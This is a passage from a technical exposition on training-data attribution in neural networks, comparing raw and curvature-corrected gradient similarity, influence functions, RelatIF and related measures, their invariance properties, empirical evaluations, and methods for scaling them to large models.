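Refitting the model with A counted twice shows why a similarity of zero between A and B is reasonable. The prediction at A falls by a third and the prediction at D by about 0.18, but the prediction at B doesn't change. This is because the model has two weights and the training set has only two distinct inputs, so the model can fit the average label at each input separately.

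### Invariance, and what breaks it

The same holds for any linear change of weights. Write the new weights as Tθ, where θ stands for the old weights and T is an invertible matrix. By the chain rule, each gradient g becomes T⁻ᵀg and the curvature matrix becomes T⁻ᵀCT⁻¹, whose inverse is TC⁻¹Tᵀ. The corrected similarity in the new weights is

(T⁻ᵀgⱼ)ᵀ (TC⁻¹Tᵀ) (T⁻ᵀgᵢ) = gⱼᵀC⁻¹gᵢ

because every T cancels. The raw similarity becomes gⱼᵀ(TᵀT)⁻¹gᵢ, which in general equals the old value only if T is a rotation or reflection. Someone free to choose the units could make any two gradients orthogonal, provided that they do not lie on the same line.

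*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that *any* way of measuring length in weight space gives invariant results if the measure is converted along with the weights. Raw similarity would be invariant too if people converted the original identity matrix. In practice, they change the weights and then use a fresh identity matrix, which is a different measure of length. With a Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, recomputing it in the new weights gives the converted matrix automatically. So the corrected measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but this invariance doesn't show that curvature is the right thing to measure.

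For a nonlinear change of weights, such as taking a weight's logarithm, the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old ones replaces T. Martens shows that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices still convert correctly, because they use only first derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the weights. The Hessian gains an extra term, the average gradient multiplied by the second derivatives of the change of weights. This term is zero for every smooth change only where the average gradient is zero, as at the end of training.

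A model with a single weight θ shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model predicts θ and the only label is 3. At θ = 1, the gradient is −2, and the Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrix are both 1. If we use log θ as the weight instead, a small change in the weight at θ = 1 changes θ by the same amount, so the curvature there should stay the same. The Gauss-Newton matrix is still 1, but the Hessian becomes −1. At θ = 3, where the gradient is zero, both matrices correctly change from 1 to 9.

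**Damping** breaks the invariance even for linear changes. It replaces C with C + λI, where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. The added term λI stays the same when the weights are converted to new units. If λ = 1 in the three-point example, the corrected cosine between A and B is 0.33 in the old units and 0 in the new ones. As λ grows, the corrected measure approaches raw similarity, apart from a constant factor. *Steering by Influence*, a 2026 paper on weighting examples when steering a language model through its activations, uses this limit to isolate what the curvature correction contributes.

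### Networks that are far apart and identical

Weights in a neural network can be rescaled by an arbitrary factor even when the units stay the same. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying all the weights into a layer of ReLU neurons, biases included, by a positive number α multiplies the layer's activations by α. Dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to show that, for every such network, infinitely many weight settings compute exactly the same function.

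Plain distance in the weights is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. The network that computes the gap between two thermometer readings has incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 moves the weights by a distance of 18 but leaves the output unchanged for every pair of readings. Setting both outgoing weights to zero moves the weights by only 1.4, but the network then always outputs 0.

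Raw gradient similarity has the same problem. Between the readings (5, 4) and (1, 0), the first layer contributed 6 to the inner product, the outgoing weights 1 and the output bias 1. Rescaling divides the first layer's contribution by α² and multiplies that of the outgoing weights by α². With α = 10, the cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.998, although the network's outputs are unchanged. Training usually doesn't produce such lopsided scales, but the definition of raw similarity allows them.

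Rescaling the layers is a linear change of weights for any fixed α, so the curvature correction should remove its effect. But moving the weights along the rescaling direction doesn't change any output, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the curvature matrix has no inverse.

One remedy is a generalised inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions where it is nonzero. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) proves that the resulting step has the same effect on the model under any smooth, invertible reparametrisation, though the weight changes themselves can differ. Similarity between points that contributed to the curvature matrix is therefore also invariant, since it depends only on how the step changes their losses. The gradient of a new point may have a component along a direction where the matrix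 is zero, and then its similarity to other points can again depend on the parametrisation. Most practitioners instead use damping, which makes the matrix invertible but makes the invariance only approximate.

### Which curvature matrix

Four matrices appear in this literature, and papers sometimes use the name of one for another. In the table, J holds the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights.

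| Matrix | What it averages over the training data | When it matches the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | Always |
| **Gauss-Newton** | JᵀMJ, where M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs | Outputs linear in the weights, or no error left on any point |
| Fisher information | ggᵀ, with labels drawn from the model's predictions | As for Gauss-Newton, with the usual losses |
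| **Empirical Fisher** | ggᵀ, with the actual labels | Correct model and plenty of data |

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that measures how the model's outputs curve as the weights change, weighted by the residuals. A network's full Hessian often has negative curvature, but the Gauss-Newton matrix can't if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the outputs. Squared error and **cross-entropy**, the standard loss for classification, both meet this condition.

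Martens shows that the Fisher information equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a broad family of losses, including squared error with fixed noise and cross-entropy with softmax. The cross-entropy case requires treating softmax as part of the loss, so that the model's outputs are the scores passed to softmax.

The empirical Fisher looks almost the same as the Fisher information but can behave very differently. For squared error, it weights each training point by its squared residual, so it is zero if the model fits every label perfectly, while the Hessian generally isn't. In the three-point example, every squared residual is 1, so the empirical Fisher and the Hessian coincide. If the residuals at (10, −1) were ±3 instead of ±1, the Hessian would stay the same, but the cosine between A and D under the empirical Fisher would rise from 0.77 to 0.96.

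Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, examined the common argument that the two matrices agree near the end of training if the model fits well. They found that the model's probabilities must also match the process that generated the labels, and that there must be enough data, relative to the model's flexibility, to recover the right weights. In one of their tests, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for logistic regression models that violated the first condition, even though those models classified at least 85% of points correctly, compared with 73% for the model that met it. On a standard regression dataset of Boston house prices, steps computed with the empirical Fisher sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

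### An equivalence that needs a condition

Khanna and colleagues claimed that influence functions and the Fisher kernel are more closely linked than their shared formula implies. They state in Proposition 3 that, if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the Hessian at the trained weights is a product of first derivatives. They concluded that Koh and Liang's compute-intensive Hessian calculation was redundant.

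The proof starts from the fact that the average gradient is zero at the trained weights, then differentiates this equation and sets the result to zero. But a function that is zero at a point can have a nonzero derivative there. For example, the loss ½θ² has gradient θ, which is zero at θ = 0, but the derivative of that gradient is 1. The derivative of the average gradient is the Hessian, so this step in effect assumes that the Hessian is zero. A zero Hessian has no inverse, so the influence function could not be computed.

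The correct identity for one data point, with p the probability that the model assigns to its label, is

second derivative of −log p = ggᵀ − (second derivative of p) / p

Averaged over the training set, the left side is the Hessian and ggᵀ becomes the empirical Fisher. The two are equal only if the last term averages to zero. If the labels come from the model's distribution, the term's expected value is zero, because probabilities add up to 1, and with enough data the average comes close. Kunstner and colleagues give this condition. The house model doesn't meet it. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood for noise with a variance of 1, but the residuals are 5 and 10, which are too large for that variance. The Hessian's entry for the price per square metre is 6,105, while the empirical Fisher's is 250,200.

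Even if the matrices agreed, the two methods would not choose the same points. For a single test point t and a single chosen training point i, Khanna and colleagues' rule maximises k(i,t)² / k(i,i), where k is the kernel, so it ignores the sign of k(i,t). With the 52 m² house as the test point and the Hessian used for both methods, the corrected similarities to the houses of 50, 96 and 100 m² are −199, 6.4 and 1.7. Maximising influence selects the 96 m² house, the most helpful, while the squared rule selects the 50 m² house, the most harmful.

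A sounder equivalence requires no assumption about the data. With squared error or softmax cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information, so an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix is the full Fisher kernel, including its matrix. Khanna and colleagues linked influence functions to a simplified version that omits the matrix.

### Stopping early, with no single best model

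The classical derivation of influence assumes that training reaches a unique minimum, where the curvature is positive in every direction. Neural networks usually have many equally good minima, and practitioners often stop training before reaching any of them. By 2022 several groups had reported that influence functions were poor at predicting the effect of removing a training point from a network's data and retraining.

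Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split this failure into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights. Influence describes changes near the trained weights.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
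- The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped early. Retraining then also continues the unfinished training, which has nothing to do with the removed point.
- *Linearisation error* comes from treating the effect of removal as a straight line.
- *Solver error* comes from approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix.

They trained networks on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling and deleted one random training example in each of 20 trials. The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a small language model trained for only ten passes through its data, non-convergence was the largest part. For logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all three gaps and both errors were small.

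Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) rather than the result of retraining. To compute the PBRF, one starts from the trained weights and changes them to raise the loss on the removed point, with penalties for changing the predictions on the training data and for moving the weights. The prediction penalty is half the squared difference between old and new predictions for squared error, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them for cross-entropy. Neither penalty uses the training labels, so computing the PBRF does not continue the model's unfinished training.

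This is almost the problem that opened the derivation of the corrected measure, with the sign of ε reversed because the point is being removed, and with damping added. If the changes are small, the solution is exactly the influence estimate with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, even if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues checked how well the estimates tracked the actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlations:

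| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with the PBRF are high partly because Bae and colleagues designed it to remove the mismatches they had identified. Still, they computed it by optimising the network, without the linear approximation, so the agreement wasn't guaranteed. Agreement on the *ranking* of examples was weaker in some cases, at 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20. Linearisation error also grew sharply when they removed more examples at once.

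Their reformulation is still in use. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, describing the PBRF as penalising distance both in the weights and in the function the network computes. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the poor performance of the original influence functions.

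### Training a little further

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, proposed a more ordinary test for someone who has only the finished model, perhaps downloaded from the internet, and cannot rerun its training. That person can't find out how much a training point contributed in the past, but can measure how sensitive the model is to it now. The test continues training from the final weights, once with all the data and once without the point, and takes the difference between the two losses on a test example. Taking the difference removes the effect of further training itself, and averaging over many random orderings of the data removes much of the noise.

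Both similarity measures can be derived as approximations to this procedure. Keeping only the slope of the training loss and penalising distance in the weights makes the estimated difference proportional to raw gradient similarity. Keeping the curvature as well makes it equal to the damped influence estimate, plus a correction if training stopped early. The correction arises because the weights change during further training, which changes the removed point's gradient. Earlier methods omit this correction, as did Wei and colleagues in their experiments.

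They compared the estimates with real further training on four tables of numerical data, a set of small photographs and a set of film-review sentences, averaging over 100 random orderings. Raw similarity often agreed well with the real training at first, but less well as training continued. Agreement for the curvature-corrected estimates held steady or improved, but never reached raw similarity's best level within the amount of training tested. Agreement was much lower for photographs and sentences than for the numerical tables.

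The early success of raw similarity is expected because raw gradients describe the effect of a single small step. It is disappointing that the corrected estimates didn't gain a larger lead later on. The corrected measure describes where the weights would settle under the penalties, and limited further training may not bring them there. Poor approximations of the inverse matrix may also have contributed, since results varied between methods that approximate the same formula.

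### Similarity without retraining

The corrected measure may still be useful as a similarity even though it fails to predict the effects of retraining. The result of retraining from scratch depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Similarity for a trained model concerns only that model, so it can reasonably be defined by a small disturbance around the current weights. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the measure is defined and is a valid kernel at any weights, whether or not training has finished.

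An uncorrected Hessian doesn't offer the same guarantee. In the one-weight model that used a logarithm, the gradient at θ = 1 was −2 and the Hessian was −1, so the point's similarity to itself would be (−2) × (−2) / (−1) = −4. Taken literally, this negative value means that fitting the point would make the model worse on that point.

The PBRF results support the similarity interpretation for small changes to the modest networks that Bae and colleagues tested. The further-training results support it less strongly, particularly for images and text. Neither set of results justifies concluding that if two training examples have a high corrected similarity, a model trained from scratch without one would do worse on the other. The correlations with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

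## Dot product or cosine, tested on classifiers

Raw and curvature-corrected similarity are both inner products, also called dot products, so they depend on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle between them. Suppose we rank training points by their inner product with one test point t. The length of t's gradient is the same in every comparison, so it doesn't affect the order, but the lengths of the training gradients do. Since an inner product is the cosine times both lengths, training point j ranks above training point i whenever

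‖gⱼ‖ cos(t, j) > ‖gᵢ‖ cos(t, i)

A cosine is never more than 1, so Hanawa and colleagues derive a condition under which j wins however well i is aligned with t:

‖gᵢ‖ < ‖gⱼ‖ cos(t, j)

In two-class logistic regression, the length of a gradient is the size of the residual times the length of the input. If two training points have inputs of equal length, and the model gives one point's label a probability of 0.99 and the other's 0.01, the badly fitted point has a gradient 99 times as long. It then has a larger dot product with t than the well-fitted point whenever its cosine with t exceeds 1/99, or about 0.0101, even if the well-fitted point is perfectly aligned with t.

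Points with long gradients are mostly mislabelled, unusual or hard for the model. Such a point has a slightly positive cosine with many unrelated test points, and its long gradient makes the dot products large, so it appears to be a close neighbour of all of them. Euclidean distance between gradients has the opposite bias. The squared distance includes each gradient's squared length, so a long gradient is far from almost all others.

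### Dividing by self-influence

A point's **self-influence** is its curvature-corrected similarity to itself, gᵀC⁻¹g, which equals the squared length of its whitened gradient. It estimates how fast the point's own loss falls as the point gains weight in training. Self-influence is 208 for the 50 m² house, 191 for the 52 m² house, 46 for the 96 m² house and 54 for the 100 m² house. The two smaller houses have residuals twice as large as those of the two larger ones, which makes their self-influence about four times as large.

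*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used self-influence to correct a problem with using influence functions to explain predictions. The training examples with the most influence on a prediction were often outliers or mislabelled, and the same few came up for many different predictions. RelatIF therefore selects the training example that could change the loss on t most without changing the model's losses in general by more than a fixed amount.

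Giving point i extra weight ε changes the loss on t by about ε gₜᵀC⁻¹gᵢ, ignoring the sign. If C is the Fisher information, the average squared change in loss over labels drawn from the model is ε² gᵢᵀC⁻¹gᵢ. Keeping this below δ² limits ε to δ divided by the square root of i's self-influence, so the largest possible change on t is

δ × |gₜᵀC⁻¹gᵢ| / √(gᵢᵀC⁻¹gᵢ)

**RelatIF** gives the same ranking as the absolute value of the curvature-corrected cosine, which is the cosine between whitened gradients. The cosine also divides by the length of t's whitened gradient, but this doesn't change the ranking. Barshan and colleagues also define a version that limits how far the weights move, and so divides by ‖C⁻¹gᵢ‖. It picked visually similar examples in their tests, but unlike the cosine, it depends on the units of the weights.

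The RelatIF paper identified the training image with the largest positive influence for each of 10,000 test images. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, this selected only 2,704 different training images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. Selecting by RelatIF instead gave 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.94. For a small convolutional network trained on the CIFAR10 photographs, the counts were 2,279 for influence and 8,336 for RelatIF.

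In another test, a network classified surnames by language of origin. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the most influential training examples were Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

The influential outliers were not errors of the influence formula, however. Barshan and colleagues removed the top training image for each of 100 test digits and retrained the logistic regression:

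| Image removed | Change in loss on the test image | Overall change in losses on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Highest RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest in pixels | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The most influential images affected the test digit, but they also affected everything else. The images RelatIF selected had nearly as much effect on the test digit and about a thirteenth of the effect on the training set. Barshan and colleagues note that someone looking for bad data would want to see the outliers.

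RelatIF's neighbours also mostly differed from the images nearest in pixels by Euclidean distance. The overlap was 26–35% in logistic regression on digits, depending on how many neighbours were compared, and only 2.6–5.6% in the CIFAR10 network.

### Fourteen measures on six datasets

Hanawa and colleagues wanted a measure for explanations of the form "this is a cat because it resembles these cats", and in 2020 they proposed three minimum requirements:

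- In the *model randomisation test*, the ranking of training points should change when an untrained model replaces the trained one. A measure that gives the same ranking for both is not describing the model.
- In the *identical class test*, the closest training point should have the label that the model predicts for the test point.
- In the *identical subclass test*, they merged the original classes at random into two groups, trained a model on the groups, and checked whether the closest training point came from the same original class.

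The six datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR10, questions sorted by the kind of answer they need (TREC), news items (AGNews), and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). The 13 classifiers were six logistic regressions and seven neural networks. The largest network had 2.2 million weights, and the other models each had at most about 31,000. Each test was repeated ten times, with 500 test points each time.

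The table gives the average share of test points that passed. The influence function uses the Hessian, and the Fisher kernel is the measure Khanna and colleagues proposed. The row for the Fisher cosine averages the separate results for each model.

| Measure | Models | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 13 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 7 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
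| Cosine of all hidden layers | 7 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Raw gradient inner product | 13 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| RelatIF (Hessian cosine) | 12 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Fisher cosine | 12 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Raw gradient cosine | 13 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

All the gradient measures passed the randomisation test, as did distance and cosine in the last hidden layer. Input distance failed by definition. The cosine of all hidden layers also failed, because its rankings of digits correlated at 0.78 with those from an untrained network.

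Gradient length explains most of the low scores. Dividing it out raised the Fisher kernel's score on the class test from 0.23 to 0.96, and the raw inner product's from 0.70 to 0.996. In the CIFAR10 network, only a few training images had extremely long gradients, but the three inner-product measures repeatedly selected them for test images of every class.

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that the raw gradient cosine was the only measure to do well on all three tests and recommended it. Its score of 0.996 on the class test is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks.

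### How the residual helps

Computing a loss gradient requires a label, which a test point doesn't have, so Hanawa and colleagues used the class that the model predicted. The class test then checks whether the nearest training point has that same label, which they had already used to compute the test point's gradient.

Suppose the test photograph is the earlier one that the model called 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% truck, with the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training photograph with the label "cat" and the same probabilities has a residual cosine of 1 with it. A training photograph with the label "dog" and probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% has the residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) and a residual cosine of −0.79. In logistic regression the gradient cosine is the residual cosine times the input cosine, and the input cosine of two photographs can't be negative if the pixel values aren't. The dog photograph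 therefore can't have a higher gradient cosine with the test photograph than the cat photograph does, whatever the photographs look like.

This effect is so strong that the raw gradient cosine scored 1.00, to two decimal places, on all six logistic regressions. These included the CIFAR10 model, which classified only 35% of photographs correctly. Measures based on inputs or activations had a harder task because they use no labels.

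In the subclass test, the residual carries no information about the original class, so gradients lose this advantage and their lead almost disappears. The averages in the table also cover different sets of models, because the hidden-layer average leaves out logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. On the seven neural networks alone, the raw gradient cosine averages 0.72 and the cosine of all hidden layers 0.74. Gradients did better on the questions, the news items and the Vehicle table, while activations did better on both CIFAR10 networks (0.71 to 0.54 and 0.50 to 0.43).

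Savushkin and colleagues compared gradients only with the last hidden layer, which left open how gradients compare with all the hidden layers together. Gradients clearly retain more detail than the last layer, but the results here don't show that they beat all the layers combined. Neither measure was dependable on hard images. When all ten nearest neighbours had to share the original class, the gradient cosine passed for 6% of test images with the larger CIFAR10 network and 1% with the smaller one. The cosine of all hidden layers passed for 16% and 2%.

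### Why the curvature correction scored lower

The curvature correction lowered the scores even after normalisation, from 0.996 to 0.78 on the class test with the Hessian. It may have amplified noise. The inverse matrix magnifies the part of a gradient that lies along directions with almost no curvature, and the training data does little to determine the weights in those directions. If the magnified part is mostly noise, the nearest neighbours become close to random.

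Some of the results fit this. RelatIF's losses were mostly on CIFAR10, where it scored 0.12 and 0.13 on the class test, close to the roughly 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. It averaged 0.91 over the other ten models.

However, the Fisher cosine scored 0.93 and 0.99 on the same two CIFAR10 models. The 0.99 came from the logistic regression, where the Hessian and the Fisher information are the same matrix because the outputs are linear in the weights. Exact calculations with the same damping would have given the same ranking with either matrix, but the Hessian version scored only 0.13. The gap must therefore come from how Hanawa and colleagues computed the matrices or their inverses, or from their using the empirical Fisher in place of the Fisher information.

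They mention only one approximation of the inverse, **conjugate gradients**, which solves Cx = g iteratively without inverting C. They mention it to explain why they left out their largest network, for which it was still too slow, and they report no damping value. The method also assumes positive curvature in every direction, which a neural network's Hessian often lacks. Amplified noise may plausibly explain the Hessian results on CIFAR10, but nobody tested this, and since the Fisher cosine did so well, it can't be a general fault of whitening.

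Barshan and colleagues applied RelatIF to a CIFAR10 network of similar size with a damping value of 0.1, and their printed examples are sensible, such as similar-looking dogs for a test photo of a dog. The RelatIF row therefore overstates the evidence against the correction. But the results here don't favour it either, because the Fisher cosine scored 0.71 on the subclass test and the raw cosine scored 0.77 on the same twelve models.

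### Human classes and the model's own

A measure does well on both class tests if it agrees with categories that people chose. A model might group photographs by background colour, and a measure that reflected this accurately would fail. Hanawa and colleagues addressed this problem for the subclass test by plotting the hidden activations of their networks. The original classes formed fairly clear clusters for digits and questions, but only vague ones for CIFAR10 and the news items. Low subclass scores on CIFAR10 may therefore partly reflect what the networks had learned.

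*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) argues that the class test is misleading even as a minimum requirement. To learn which strings contain the letter "a", a model needs strings without it just as much, so the most influential example can come from the other class. Similarly, images of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish. The objection is sound for influence, which concerns the effect of training data, but it is weaker against Hanawa and colleagues' purpose, which was to find examples that users would accept as similar.

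K and Søgaard proposed a test with a known right answer. They added a small mark to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network learned to associate the mark with the digit 1. For a marked test image, a method should then rank the marked training images as the most influential. After averaging over 20 networks, every method passed on digits. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, influence functions and the raw inner product failed, while the raw gradient cosine and two methods that add up effects over the course of training passed. This test is better evidence for the cosine than the class test is, because the experimenters knew what the network was relying on.

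### Gradients and embeddings in text classifiers

An **embedding** is a list of hidden-layer activations that represents an input, usually taken from the last hidden layer. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compared rankings by embeddings and by gradients in two classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model. One classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether one sentence followed from another.

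The rankings by embedding and by gradient were only modestly correlated. Adding the Hessian hardly changed the gradient rankings, whereas normalising the gradients changed them a lot. The Hessian result is less certain because the method for approximating the inverse became unstable as more layers were included, and it was applied to at most the top five layers.

The remaining tests used only the weights of the last layer. With two classes, and ignoring the bias, the gradient cosine for those weights equals the embedding cosine if the labels agree and its negative if they don't. For the film reviews, the two rankings therefore put training sentences with the predicted label in the same order and the others in reverse order.

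One of these tests removed the 500 top-ranked training examples for a test sentence, retrained the classifier, and measured the change in the probability of its original prediction. Another was based on a known shortcut, predicting that one sentence follows from another if they share many words. For test pairs the classifier got wrong this way, a good measure should retrieve training pairs that also share many words.

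| Ranking | Change in probability, reviews | Change in probability, sentence pairs | Word overlap of top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Embedding distance | −0.54 | −0.27 | 0.56 |
| Embedding cosine | −0.43 | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| Raw gradient inner product | −0.52 | −0.45 | 0.43 |
| Influence function | −0.53 | −0.41 | 0.43 |
| Raw gradient cosine | −0.53 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
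| RelatIF | −0.54 | −0.35 | 0.55 |

On the sentence pairs, the two inner products found the examples whose removal mattered most, while the cosines found the examples that shared the shortcut. Barshan and colleagues' retraining results are consistent with this. The length of an example's gradient helps predict its effect but makes it harder to judge how similar it is to another example. However, the removal test covered only 50 test sentences per task. When 50 examples were removed instead of 500, the gradient cosine did no better than chance on the sentence pairs.

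Embedding similarity worked about as well as normalised gradients for finding the shortcut, and it was much faster to compute. For one test sentence, it took under a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with under a hundredth of a second for influence over the last layer and about five minutes for influence over the top five layers.

### One model or one training run

Training the same network on the same data from different random starting weights can change a data point's neighbours. K and Søgaard measured this change in small image networks that each separated two classes, either the digits 0 and 1 or the letters A and B. They scored about 1,000 training images against each of 200 test images, then used rank correlation to compare the scores from networks that differed only in their starting weights. A correlation of 1 means two networks put the training images in the same order, and 0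 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation, digits | Rank correlation, letters | Shared top tenth, digits | Shared top tenth, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal and retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26% | 27% |
| Raw gradient inner product | 0.66 | 0.91 | 59% | 63% |
| Raw gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.82 | 55% | 35% |

The labels explain much of the gradient cosine's apparent stability. With two equally large classes, two rankings that placed every image with the matching label above all the others, but were otherwise random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75 and share 20% of their top tenth. Against that baseline, the gradient cosine's 0.82 and 35% on the letters are unimpressive. Changing the order of the training data or the number of images per training step also changed the rankings, though usually less.

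Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways and should then have different neighbours, so this variation isn't necessarily an error in a similarity defined on one trained model. It does matter for conclusions about the dataset or about the next network trained on it, and for these K and Søgaard recommend averaging over many networks. Averaging over two separate sets of 20 networks raised the gradient cosine's shared top tenth to 89% on digits and 62% on letters, but the influence function's rank correlation stayed at zero.

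In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for the randomness of training by treating each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. They define a training point's influence as how removing it changes this distribution. The change can be measured in the average output, in the variance, or by the **Wasserstein distance**, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

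These choices can pick out different points. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so the neighbour had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found training images whose removal would change the variance but barely change the average, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

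They describe the removal of single points as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many training runs, so a low correlation with one retrained model is weak evidence against a similarity measure.

They also prove a result that links the curvature correction to individual runs. **Unrolled differentiation** calculates how a run's final weights depend on a training point by differentiating through every training step. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the run settles at a local minimum, then under some further conditions this calculation converges to C⁻¹g, where C is the Hessian at that minimum. If C has no inverse, a generalised inverse replaces it. The limit can also include a component along directions of zero curvature. The proof doesn't require a single best model, so each run has its own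 minimum, curvature and similarities. In a network trained to predict concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the extra component had almost no effect on the predictions.

On this account, curvature-corrected similarity describes one model and approximates how its training run would have ended with slightly different data. A claim about the dataset requires repeating the calculation on several runs. The experiments used small networks and don't explain K and Søgaard's result for influence functions. Damping is a more likely cause of that result than retraining noise, since computing an influence function involves no retraining. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

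Even the distribution over training runs is too narrow a target for models that help produce their own training data, for example by choosing actions and learning from the results. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one data point for such a model also changes its later training data, and no calculation on a fixed dataset includes this effect.

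## Estimating the curvature in large networks

A model with a billion weights has a gradient with a billion entries for every data point. At four bytes per entry, one gradient takes up 4 gigabytes, and the gradients of a million training texts take up 4 million. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so it has 10¹⁸ entries and would fill 4 billion gigabytes. Every curvature-corrected similarity for a large network therefore uses a substitute for this matrix, and the substitutes differ in how much of the curvature they keep.

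### No matrix, or only its diagonal

The simplest substitute is the identity matrix, which gives raw gradient similarity. **TracIn**, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, also uses raw inner products but takes them from the history of training. A training step of size η on point i lowers the loss on point j by about η gᵢ·gⱼ. Adding this up over every step t on point i gives

TracIn(i, j) = Σ ηₜ gᵢ(t) · gⱼ(t)

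where the gradients are those at the weights of step t. In practice the sum runs over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use only the last checkpoint, which brings the measure back to raw similarity.

A diagonal matrix keeps one curvature value per weight, so it is no larger than a gradient, and each gradient entry is divided by the value for its weight. Optimisers such as Adam already keep a diagonal estimate during training. However, a diagonal matrix leaves out the links between weights. In the house model, raising the price per square metre and lowering the base price nearly cancel out, and this link appears in the Hessian's off-diagonal entry, 74.5, which is the average floor area. The corrected cosine between the houses of 50 and 100 m² was −0.06 with the full matrix, but it is 0.94 with only the diagonal,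 much closer to the raw cosine of over 0.999.

### Compressing the gradients

**Random projection** shrinks the gradients themselves. We draw a table P with k rows and one column per weight, fill it at random with 1/√k and −1/√k, and store the k numbers Pg instead of g. For two gradients g and h, the compressed inner product is

(Pg) · (Ph) = gᵀPᵀPh

Every diagonal entry of PᵀP is the sum of k terms, each equal to 1/k, so it is exactly 1. Every other entry is a sum of k random signs divided by k, so it averages zero and is typically about 1/√k in size. The compressed inner product is therefore the true one plus noise of roughly ‖g‖‖h‖/√k. For a cosine, the noise is about 1/√k, however many weights the model has.

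With k = 10,000, each gradient shrinks from 4 gigabytes to 40 kilobytes, and the estimated cosine between two gradients is typically off by about 0.01. Distinguishing a cosine of 0.001 from zero would require a k of more than a million.

For a billion weights and k = 10,000, P would have 10¹³ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this by compressing each layer's gradient separately, multiplying its table of entries by a small random table on each side. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two tables of 64 × 4,096 reduce the gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096. The two tables together hold about half a million numbers, while a single projection to the same size would need 69 billion.

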